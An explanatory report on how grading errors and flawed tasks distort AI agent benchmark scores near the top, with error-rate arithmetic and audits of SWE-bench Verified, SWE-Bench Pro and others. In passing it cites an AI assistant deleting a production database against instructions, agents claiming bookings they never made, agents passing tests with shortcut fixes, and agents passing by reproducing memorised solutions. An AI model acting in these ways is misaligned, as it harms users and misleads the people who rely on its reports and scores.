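# Benchmark errors and score ceilings in measuring the last few per cent of AI agent reliability

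## What an agent benchmark measures and why the last few per cent matter

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or changing records in a database. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks and a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The result is usually the percentage of tasks that the agent completed. AI companies publish these percentages in the documents that accompany new models, and researchers use them to track how fast the field is progressing. Some developers also use them to inform decisions about deployment and safety, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

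A score of 30 per cent is fairly easy to interpret, since the agent cannot do most of the tasks. A score of 97 per cent is harder to interpret because the missing three points may come from the agent's failures, mistakes in the tasks, or both, and the score alone does not show which.

### One task from start to finish

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark that tests AI agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that each of its 89 tasks has a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment with the files and programs the task needs), a suite of tests, and a reference solution that the benchmark's creators consider correct.

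Suppose a shop has a program that prints its monthly sales report. The instruction is to fix the report, which crashes for any month without orders, so that such a month appears with a total of zero. The container holds the shop's code and a copy of its order database. The reference solution is a four-line fix that an engineer wrote. The agent can use the instruction and anything it finds in the container, but it can't see the reference solution or the tests.

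The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its steps and enforces limits on time or cost. The model asks to list the files, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. The model then opens the file that builds the report, reproduces the crash, notices that the code looks for the first order in an empty list, adds a check, runs the report again and stops. That might take a dozen steps. Tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) run to hundreds of steps, and the agent continues until it succeeds or times out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so the same model may score differently with other tools or a tighter time limit.

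Once the agent stops, the grader decides between pass and fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of hidden tests used in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks built from real issues in open-source Python projects. Tests in one group fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. The other group consists of regression tests, which pass both before and after a correct repair and catch changes that break something else. The agent passes only if every test passes. For the shop's report, there might be two tests of the new behaviour (an empty month shows zero, a year with one empty month still adds up) and fourteen regression tests, and passing fifteen of the sixteen would count as a failure. *Meta-Task* (2026) sets out a task format in which a script runs the tests and writes a 1 or a 0 into a file.

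The grading method depends on the task. For an agent that books flights, a program can check the final state of the database. Anthropic distinguishes this outcome from the transcript, the full record of the attempt, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. For essays or research reports, which a test suite can't grade, a second language model often acts as judge. Most agent benchmarks still reduce each attempt to pass or fail, which can discard a lot of information. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures the query's running time but records only whether it meets a threshold, so a query that barely passes and one that runs ten times faster both score 1.

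### From verdicts to one percentage

The score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports 21 passes on a 36-task portion of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a score of 58.33 per cent. Because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, careful evaluators run each task several times and average over the attempts.

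A leaderboard doesn't show how few tasks make up the last few per cent of a score. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, each task is worth about 1.1 points, so the last five per cent consists of four or five tasks. An agent that attempts each task once can score 98.9 or 100, but nothing in between. On SWE-bench Verified, each task is worth 0.2 points and the last five per cent is 25 tasks. Near the top of the scale, the score depends about as much on how well those 25 tasks are written as on what the agent can do.

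The percentage also doesn't show which tasks failed or how badly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that it cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The difference matters a lot in practice because a company can assign the tasks an agent is known to fail to a person, but it can do little about failures that could happen on any task.

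### What the last points mean for unattended work

The arithmetic below is for an agent that does 1,000 jobs a week, 200 on each working day. The assumptions are that failures are independent and, for now, that the agent's benchmark score equals its success rate on those jobs.

| Success rate | Failures per week | Failures per year | Chance of a day without any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5,200 | less than one in a billion |
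| 99% | 10 | 520 | about 13% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 52 | about 82% |

The failure rate is the useful number for anyone who relies on an agent, and near the top of the scale a small gain in score reduces it greatly. Raising the score from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point but removes nine in ten failures, the same proportion as raising it from 90 to 99 per cent.

How much the last few per cent matter depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. When a programmer reads every change that a coding assistant proposes, a 90 per cent success rate may save a lot of time. In an unattended workflow, the agent's output takes effect without review. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

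Human review also gets less efficient as agents improve. A reviewer who checks finished jobs at random finds a fault in about one job in ten when the agent is 90 per cent reliable. At 99.9 per cent, the reviewer has to read about a thousand jobs, a week's output, to find one. Few companies would pay for that, so they have to rely on the failure rate measured by the benchmark, at a level of reliability where the result depends on a handful of tasks.

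Success rates don't show how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. One such event can do more harm than a year of badly formatted reports. They also note that the strictest level of a widely used industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Most agent failures are not dangerous in that sense, so this figure is only loosely comparable with a 99 per cent success rate, but benchmarks of a few hundred tasks are far too small to test for failure rates that low.

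### Two readings of a remaining failure

If the grader gives the repair of the shop's report a 0, the agent may have made a real mistake. For example, its change might have made empty months work but altered the rounding of all the others, which a regression test caught. The 0 may also be a false failure, which is correct work that the grader marks as failed. This could happen if a hidden test checks for the log message "No orders found", which the reference solution writes but the instruction never mentions. Test conditions can also cause a false failure, for instance when the test machine runs out of memory halfway through. Anthropic advises reading the transcripts, since they often show whether the agent made a genuine mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

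Graders also err in the agent's favour by passing work that is wrong, incomplete or unearned, which is called a false pass. For example, the agent might make the report print zero whenever anything goes wrong. All sixteen tests would pass because none of them covers a lost database connection, but the report could later show a total of zero for a month in which the shop made sales. False passes inflate the score, and nobody finds them by reviewing only the failures.

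False failures create a score ceiling, which is the highest score that honest, correct work can reach on the benchmark. If two tasks in a hundred reject every correct solution, the ceiling is 98 per cent. These tasks hardly matter when an agent scores 50 per cent, because they are only two of its fifty failures, but at 97 per cent they are two of its three failures. The same flawed tasks can therefore account for most of the remaining failures once agents score near the ceiling.

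In February 2026, after the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. Its stated aim for a sound benchmark is that a failure should reflect a genuine limit of the model and a pass should reflect a complete and valid solution.

Mistaking real failures for benchmark noise does harm, and so does the reverse. Suppose an agent scores 97 per cent, and the company using it treats the missing three points as noise and stops reviewing its work. If those points are a real tail (rare failures that are the agent's own and would also occur on well-made tasks), about 30 of the 1,000 jobs it does each week will go wrong without review. Developers can make the same mistake. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*,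 describe a common view that the leftover errors on older tests are label noise, meaning mistakes in the answer key. They cleaned fifteen such tests and found real model failures as well as bad questions. Developers who held the common view had no reason to look for those failures.

If instead the agent is sound and the tasks are at fault, the company pays reviewers to search for 30 faulty jobs a week that do not exist. Engineers look for a weakness the agent does not have or, worse, train it to pass the flawed tests, so it learns to write log messages that no user asked for. Forecasters see scores level off and conclude that agents have reached a lasting limit. An understated score can also be a safety problem. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, and warns that flawed evaluations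 can misrepresent safety cases.

Which mistake is worse depends on how the score is used. If it will decide whether an agent can work alone, dismissing rare but real failures as benchmark errors seems worse, because a false alarm wastes reviewers' time, while a missed failure can let the agent do damage. If the score is meant to show how capable agents have become, flawed tasks are the greater concern. In either case, it isn't safe to blame a whole batch of failures on the agent or on the benchmark. If an agent fails three of 100 tasks, one failure may be the agent's fault and two the grader's, and a few of the 97 passes may be undetected failures.

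### The usual life of a benchmark

The question often stays open because researchers move on from benchmarks when scores get high. Vendrow and colleagues describe a regular pattern in which researchers create a benchmark that current models mostly fail, with scores below 50 per cent. Scores rise and then flatten, often at around 90 to 95 per cent, and the field puts the remaining errors down to label noise and turns to something harder. For example, leading models reached about 95 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and some developers then left it out of their release documents.

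There are two reasons for this. The first is the need to rank models. A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score near the top and cannot be told apart statistically, so it no longer helps anyone choose between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) computed a saturation index for 60 text-based benchmarks and rated 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. The paper does not treat saturation as bad in itself, since it can mean that models have mastered a task, but it can also mean that the benchmark no longer detects differences that still exist. The second reason is a preference for benchmarks that leave room for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models start at 0.1 to 10 per cent on a new benchmark, and treats a benchmark as already dead if the top model starts at 80 per cent. Retirement is now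 an expected stage, and *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice, places it last in a benchmark's life cycle, when the benchmark is saturated or replaced.

Agent benchmarks have been replaced quickly, some of them while top scores were still well below 90 per cent. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose to over 80 per cent within about a year, from a starting point that Anthropic has given as both 30 and 40 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 documents that accompanied the flagship models of seven companies, and last found it in April 2026, when the top ten agents solved between 76 and 80 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI had meanwhile recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on its 731 public tasks in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the tasks and withdrew the recommendation. Dong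 and colleagues also calculated that only a third of the agent results in a typical flagship document are comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship. Because benchmarks change so often, few published series of scores run long enough to show what happens between 95 and 100 per cent.

There are good reasons to retire a benchmark, and a harder one reveals more about what the best agents can newly do, but less about what they can do every time. Vendrow and colleagues distinguish the capabilities frontier, the most advanced tasks that models can perform, from the reliability frontier, the most advanced tasks that they perform consistently without error. A new benchmark on which scores start near zero measures the capabilities frontier. Measuring the reliability frontier requires easier tasks, near-perfect scores and an answer key accurate enough that every remaining failure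 is a real one. The habit of retiring benchmarks removes the incentive to build such a test.

Some product teams keep old tasks in use. Anthropic describes how tasks with a high pass rate can "graduate" to a regression suite, which a team runs continuously and expects the agent to pass almost completely. Such a suite quickly shows when an update has broken something, but telling whether an agent fails once in a hundred jobs or once in a thousand takes far more attempts than a quick check involves. Continuing to use an old public benchmark unchanged is not enough either. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) warned that benchmarks kept in use near saturation become misleading, because more and more of the remaining gains come from fitting models to the peculiarities of the test.

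## How grading errors distort a score near the top

Two numbers are enough to work out how far a faulty grader moves a score. The false-failure rate, written a, is the probability that the grader fails an attempt that was in fact correct. The false-pass rate, written b, is the probability that it passes an attempt that was in fact wrong. If an agent truly succeeds on a share p of its attempts, its observed score S will on average be

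S = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Here p(1 − a) is the correct work the grader accepts, and (1 − p)b is the wrong work it accepts.

Suppose a grader fails 5 per cent of correct attempts and passes 2 per cent of wrong ones, and an agent with a true success rate of 99 per cent makes 1,000 attempts. On average, the grader fails 49.5 of the 990 correct attempts and passes 0.2 of the 10 wrong ones, so the agent scores 94.1 per cent. Of the 59.3 recorded failures, only 9.8, or about one in six, are real mistakes by the agent.

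An a of 5 per cent is realistic. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks in physics, reviewers found that 9 of 168 runs had been wrongly failed. That is 5.4 per cent of all runs, and a higher percentage of the correct runs.

The table below keeps the same grader and changes only the agent.

| True success | Observed score | Recorded failures per 1,000 attempts | Real failures among them | Real share |
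|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.2% | 608 | 588 | 97% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 143 | 98 | 69% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 97 | 49 | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 59 | 10 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 51 | 1 | 2% |

As true success rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, real failures drop from 98 to 1, but false failures stay between 45 and 50 because the grader rejects a fixed share, a, of correct work, and nearly all the work is correct. The scores also bunch together just below 95 per cent, the score of an agent that never failed. This score ceiling equals 1 − a.

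In medical testing, the real share is called the negative predictive value, the probability that a negative result is correct. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, which in the notation used here is (1 − p)(1 − b) / [(1 − p)(1 − b) + pa].

Grading errors can raise a score as well as lower it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false passes and false failures cancel when true success equals b/(a + b). The score is too high when true success is below that point and too low when it is above. For the grader in the table, the crossing point is 29 per cent. For a grader that rejects 1 per cent of correct work and accepts 40 per cent of wrong work, it is 97.6 per cent, so an agent with a true success rate of 95 per cent would score about 96. A single accuracy figure for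 a grader therefore isn't much use. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports that AI graders with similar overall accuracy can err in different directions, and that changing the grader's language model shifts the direction.

### Working back from the score

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of true success:

p = (S − b)/(1 − a − b)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in an epidemiology journal in 1978. It estimates how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and flags some healthy people. Lee and colleagues apply the same correction to AI judges. With a at 5 per cent and b at 2 per cent, the correction turns an observed score of 94.1 per cent back into 99 per cent.

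The correction fails when a + b equals 1. The grader then passes right and wrong work equally often, so the denominator is zero and the score contains no information about the agent. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, note that the formula still works for a grader that does worse than chance (a + b above 1). They add that the error rates must be transportable, meaning that rates measured on one sample must also hold for the sample under study. For an agent benchmark, a value of a measured on last year's agent must hold for this year's. Measuring the rates requires knowing which attempts in the first sample were truly correct.

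Transportability is hard to satisfy because false failures are not spread evenly across tasks. Many come from particular tasks whose graders reject almost any valid solution. If weak agents never solve those tasks, the false-failure rate a will be low for them and will rise as agents improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) makes the general point that a grader can treat all agents alike on every task and still have different overall error rates for two agents, because the agents solve different tasks.

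Published audits also tend to report a different quantity from a. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 failed runs and found that 15.3 per cent of the fail verdicts were wrong. That is a share of the failures, while a is a share of the correct attempts. If 15 per cent of failures were false and there were no false passes, a would be 1.6 per cent at a score of 90 per cent. At a score of 40 per cent, a would be about 18 per cent, since 9 of every 49 correct attempts would have been marked as failures. If that rate held for every later agent, a perfect one would score only 82 per cent. An audit of an early, weak agent can therefore look reassuring even when the benchmark has a very low ceiling.

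### Why the correction fails near the top

For example, an agent has an observed score of 94 per cent, and the grader passes 2 per cent of its failed attempts (b). If the grader also rejects 3 per cent of its successful attempts (a), the corrected success rate is 96.8 per cent. If a is 6 per cent, the corrected rate is exactly 100 per cent. For a company that gives the agent 1,000 jobs a week, this three-point difference in a changes the estimate from 32 failed jobs a week to none.

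The score can at least rule out some values of a. If a were 7 per cent, the true success rate would be 101 per cent. Edwards and colleagues interpret such impossible results as a sign that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed score. But every a from 0 to 6 per cent is compatible with a score of 94, giving true success rates from 93.9 to 100 per cent.

At a score of 40 per cent, the same two values of a give true success rates of 40.0 and 41.3 per cent, or 600 and 587 failures per 1,000 attempts. Hardly any decision would depend on that difference, partly because a weak agent produces less correct work for the grader to reject, but mainly because thirteen false failures are few compared with almost 600 real ones.

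The false-pass rate has much less influence on the correction at this end of the scale. With a score of 94 per cent and an a of 5 per cent, the estimate is 98.9 per cent if b is zero and 98.8 per cent if b is 10 per cent. Lee and colleagues' variance formula for the corrected estimate likewise multiplies the uncertainty about a by p² and the uncertainty about b by (1 − p)², which are 0.94 and 0.0009 when true success is 97 per cent. An evaluator correcting a high score should therefore put nearly all the checking effort into finding out how many correct attempts the grader rejects.

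Measuring a, the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects, takes a lot of checking. If a reviewer confirms 100 correct attempts by hand and finds that the grader rejected five, the 95 per cent interval for a runs from about 2 to 11 per cent. Narrowing it to one percentage point either side takes roughly 1,800 correct attempts. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the common form of the correction treats the error rates as known with certainty, so its intervals are too narrow.

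Epidemiologists have the same difficulty at the other end of the scale, when a disease is rare and most positive results may be false. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The study that had validated the test included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for that false-positive rate lowers the estimate to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the validation sample of 32 uninfected people. An early coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the survey's updated unweighted estimate was 1.2 per cent, while the plausible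 false-positive rates ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. One reanalysis put the true figure between 0 and 2.1 per cent.

A score cannot be corrected if the grader records no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the conversations of a deployed transaction agent. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a judge that does better than chance flags nothing, the corrected estimate is zero defects or fewer.

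### Error rates that differ between agents

A grader that does better than chance and has the same error rates a and b for every agent shrinks the gaps between agents but keeps their order. In the table, the true gap of four points between the agents at 95 and 99 per cent appears as 3.7 points. The order can change if the error rates differ between agents, and there are good reasons to expect that they do.

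In the shop's sales report example, the hidden test looks for the log message "No orders found". An agent that logs "Nothing sold this month" has done the job but fails the test. The reference solution may have been in another agent's training data, which researchers call contamination, and that agent may pass by reproducing the expected message word for word. The grader therefore rejects unusual correct solutions more often than memorised ones. An agent that has memorised enough solutions can score above the ceiling for agents that solve the tasks themselves.

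Suppose agent A writes conventional code and truly succeeds on 97 per cent of tasks, and the grader wrongly rejects 2 per cent of its correct solutions (a = 2 per cent). Agent B truly succeeds on 99 per cent, but it solves problems in ways that the benchmark's creators did not foresee, and its a is 6 per cent. If the grader wrongly accepts 2 per cent of each agent's failures (b = 2 per cent), A scores 95.1 per cent and B scores 93.1 per cent. B scores two points lower than A even though it makes a third as many mistakes.

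Li writes out the gap between two agents' scores in a form that shows when this happens. With A's numbers marked 1 and B's marked 2, it is

S₂ − S₁ = (1 − a₁ − b₁)(p₂ − p₁) − (a₂ − a₁)p₂ + (b₂ − b₁)(1 − p₂)

If the grader is good, the true gap, p₂ − p₁, counts almost in full toward the measured gap. The difference in false-failure rates has weight p₂, which is close to 1 for a strong agent, and the difference in false-pass rates has weight 1 − p₂, which is close to 0. Near the top, the measured order of two agents therefore depends mainly on whether their true gap is larger than the gap between their false-failure rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) derives a similar result for comparing prompts and traces the reasoning to work on misclassification from 1954 and 1977.

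The best-known evidence from machine learning that answer-key errors favour some models over others predates agents. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. For ImageNet, a large image collection, it also compared 34 image classifiers before and after correcting the labels. The overall ranking hardly changed, but the ranking on the images with wrong labels nearly reversed. On those images, correction moved NASNet, a large model, from first to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. The larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, so a model might answer "cheetah" for a tiger that the key also called a cheetah.

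Northcutt and colleagues also removed correctly labelled images at random to simulate a noisier test set. When the mislabelled share rose from 2.9 to 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected accuracy. Something similar may happen in a benchmark near saturation without anyone removing tasks, because once all the leading agents pass the sound tasks, most of the remaining differences between them come from the flawed ones. This is only an analogy, since an image classifier picks one label from a list and an agent can solve a task in many ways. But that freedom probably gives agents more room to differ in how often a grader misjudges them.

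Dong and colleagues measured how false passes differ among the top 30 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, using the results of stricter tests on the code changes that had passed. The stricter tests rejected 17.7 per cent of the median agent's passes, and the figure ranged from 10.8 to 23.2 per cent across agents, more than chance would explain. Correcting for this cut the group of agents statistically tied with the leader from 23 to five. It also reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with unequal scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise before the correction, and the reversals are not strong evidence that grading errors change rankings.

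These were false passes, at scores of around 80 per cent. False failures matter more near the top, but Dong and colleagues found no agent-by-agent figures for them and had to simulate them instead. With false-failure rates of 5 to 25 per cent, the same for every agent, no neighbouring pair of agents became distinguishable. When the rates differed between agents, this happened in at most 9 per cent of simulated runs. How much rankings move near the ceiling has therefore not yet been measured.

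Li compared the verdicts of three AI judges with hidden test results for code changes from 35 agents that shared one harness, on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the median agent, two of the judges accepted about 66 per cent of the changes that had failed the tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol accepted 40 per cent. These rates varied between agents, from 2 to 69 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, and rose with ability. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

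If this pattern continues towards the top, it will hide real failures more than it distorts the score. A b of 66 per cent adds only 0.66 points to the score of an agent that truly succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but graders then miss about two of every three real failures, and the share they miss grows as agents improve. Whether the pattern continues is a guess, because Li's agents solved only 20 to 78 per cent of the tasks. The hidden tests were also imperfect. Another AI model, which saw the reference solution but not the verdicts, disputed the test result for 23 per cent of the sampled solutions that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. Some of the judges' apparent false passes may therefore have been correct, although the rate of disputes did not rise with the agents' ability.

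The clearest reversal in Li's study is on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations that scores the final state of a database. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the database check, but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The shop's policy barred agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check ignores the rule, but the judge cited it in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. It is debatable whether these rejections were grading errors, since the judge was instructed to check whether the agent had followed the policy.

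Some differences between agents' scores come from faults in the test software. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) lists faults that looked like ordinary results, including a grader that did not run and an action that the agent never took.

Correcting each agent's score separately would solve the problem in principle, but it requires separate error rates for each agent. Reusing another agent's rates can make a comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction divides any mismatch between the agents' error rates by 1 − a − b. For the grader in the table this is 0.93, which barely enlarges the mismatch. For Li's judges the median values were between 0.19 and 0.38, which multiplies it by roughly 2.6 to 5.3. When Li corrected each new agent version with its predecessor's error rates, the average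 error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made the result worse in 59 of 60 cases. Fiedler found a case on exam questions in which shared error rates gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

Li recommends checking both versions' current outputs on the same tasks. With 80 such tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two coding agents was 14.9 points wide on average. Adding an AI judge's verdicts in the most efficient way narrowed it to 14.2 points, still more than three times the 4-point gap between an agent at 95 per cent and one at 99.

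## Tasks that fail correct work

The false-failure rate depends largely on how people build the tasks. SWE-bench and its successors draw their tasks from the history of software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue, and a developer responds with a pull request, a proposed code change that usually comes with tests. The benchmark gives the agent the issue as its instruction, keeps the developer's change as the reference solution, and uses the developer's tests as the hidden grader. But the developer wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers, and had no reason to make them accept other working fixes. OpenAI attributes many of the mismatches it found between instructions and tests to this way of building tasks.

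### Missing details and unrequested work

The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, the part of the code-checking tool pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made the change added a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the user's issue report never mentions it. An agent that produces correct diagrams using a function with another name still fails, because the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams. OpenAI calls such tests narrow because they enforce the details of one implementation.

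The unstated detail can also be a value. Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a task in which the agent has to stop a date field in Django, a framework for building websites, from crashing when someone submits an enormous year, month or day. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a harsher case, from the original SWE-bench, in which the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored one of a function's settings. The test expects the function to warn users that the setting will be removed, in the exact wording that the developers settled on in a pull request discussion that the agent can't see.

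Some unstated requirements are fair. Aggarwal and Hu imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the instruction, but not the tests or the original fix. They consider the tests fair if every correct fix these developers might reasonably write would pass. A test that expects a standard type of error meets this criterion, since a careful developer would choose that type anyway. Fairness is sometimes hard to judge because the surrounding code may settle a detail that the instruction leaves open. OpenAI therefore gave its reviewing agents access to each project's code in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges saw only the instruction and the tests, so they may object to some details that an agent could have looked up in the code.

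In other tasks, the tests check work that the agent was not asked to do. One example is sympy-18199, from the Python algebra library SymPy. It concerns the function nthroot_mod, which finds the numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division by p. The agent receives a description of only one issue, that the function misses the solution zero when the remainder is zero. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues with the function, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

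OpenAI first called such tests "wide". In July 2026 it renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which attributes the fault to the prompt instead of the tests. Either label fits, because someone could repair the SymPy task by describing the other two issues in the prompt or by deleting their tests.

### Wrong answers, impossible tasks and faulty graders

A task's reference solution and tests can share a mistake. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should return true when a value is absent from a list. Its developers first wrote the operator to do the opposite and later corrected it. A SWE-Bench Pro task still uses the earlier tests, which expect "false" when the operator checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, so an agent has to reproduce the bug to pass.

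A task's instruction and its test may also contradict each other. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task whose instruction describes a function that receives one element of a web page, while the hidden test passes the function the whole document.

Some tasks are impossible in the environment where they run. Dong and colleagues audited computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs, and found one such task in OSWorld, a benchmark that runs desktop tasks on a virtual machine. The agent has to show the battery percentage, but the folder where the system keeps its power data is empty. In another case, the agent was given a question about places to eat, but got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA, a test to block bots, from the next.

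The grading software can fail even when the instruction, the tests and the environment are sound. In another Flipt task, every correct change has to update an example configuration file. The hidden tests include their own edit to that file, and the old grading software couldn't apply it on top of the agent's edit, so it recorded a failure. According to Dan and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to such conflicts. Dan and colleagues also discarded 16 tasks in which the list of required tests named a whole test file, so an unrelated or unstable test anywhere in the file would fail a correct solution. Outside coding, text matching is a common cause of such errors. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, for example, an agent correctly picked out the five single-book recommendations among ten posts about books, but the grader marked it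 as failed.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, was already the result of a large clean-up. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem. They flagged 61.1 per cent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 per cent for vague instructions, and the screening removed 68.3 per cent in total. The score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, with its best open-source harness rose from 16 to 33.2 per cent. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening mainly removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

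As in SWE-bench, unfair tests were common in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of AI models to audit 2,265 of its tasks. The audit counted a task as faulty only if its tests, when run, rejected a specific alternative fix. It found such a fix for 1,091 tasks, or 48 per cent, and both model families upheld the verdict for 963 of them. Running the tests proves that they reject the fix, but an AI model still judged whether the fix was reasonable.

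In February 2026, OpenAI published a second review, of the 500 tasks that had survived the screening. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or instructions for 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. The tests were narrow in 35.5 per cent and wide in 18.8 per cent, and the other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI judged that these faults made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

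One likely reason three reviewers per task missed so much is that a strict test is easy to overlook until someone writes a correct solution that it rejects, and few agents could write one in 2024. Dan and colleagues found the same thing on SWE-Bench Pro, where reading strong agents' failed runs revealed 39 doubtful tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had not flagged.

The 59.4 per cent is 82 tasks, of which about 49 have narrow tests, 26 wide tests and 7 other faults. If all 82 rejected all correct work and the other 418 were sound, the score ceiling would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. On these assumptions, the leading agent would have solved about 97 per cent of the sound tasks.

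Neither assumption is safe. OpenAI's phrase "extremely difficult or impossible" does not rule out some passes, and its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case using details remembered from its training data. If an agent with a score of 80.9 per cent passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, it would have solved only about 89 per cent of the sound ones. Even when the flawed tasks are known, the same score could therefore mean a real failure rate of 3 per cent or 11 per cent, depending on how many of them the agent passed.

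The audit does not show that the other 362 tasks are sound, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed. They would have missed a strict test if o3 usually made the same choice as the original developer, though an agent that chose differently might fail it. Ten more flawed tasks would lower the ceiling by two points. OpenAI also reported no comparison group of tasks that o3 solved reliably, which would have shown how often engineers object to tests that cause no trouble in practice.

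### Checking the estimate on all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu's study partly fills this gap because it includes every task in the benchmark. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's instruction and tests. The study flagged a task only if both judges concluded that the tests would fail some reasonable correct fix. On 206 tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and agents' results, the pair flagged 89 per cent of the tasks with unfair tests and 4 per cent of the sound ones. Across the whole benchmark they flagged 117 tasks, or 23 per cent. Correcting this count for the judges' error rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula gives about 113.

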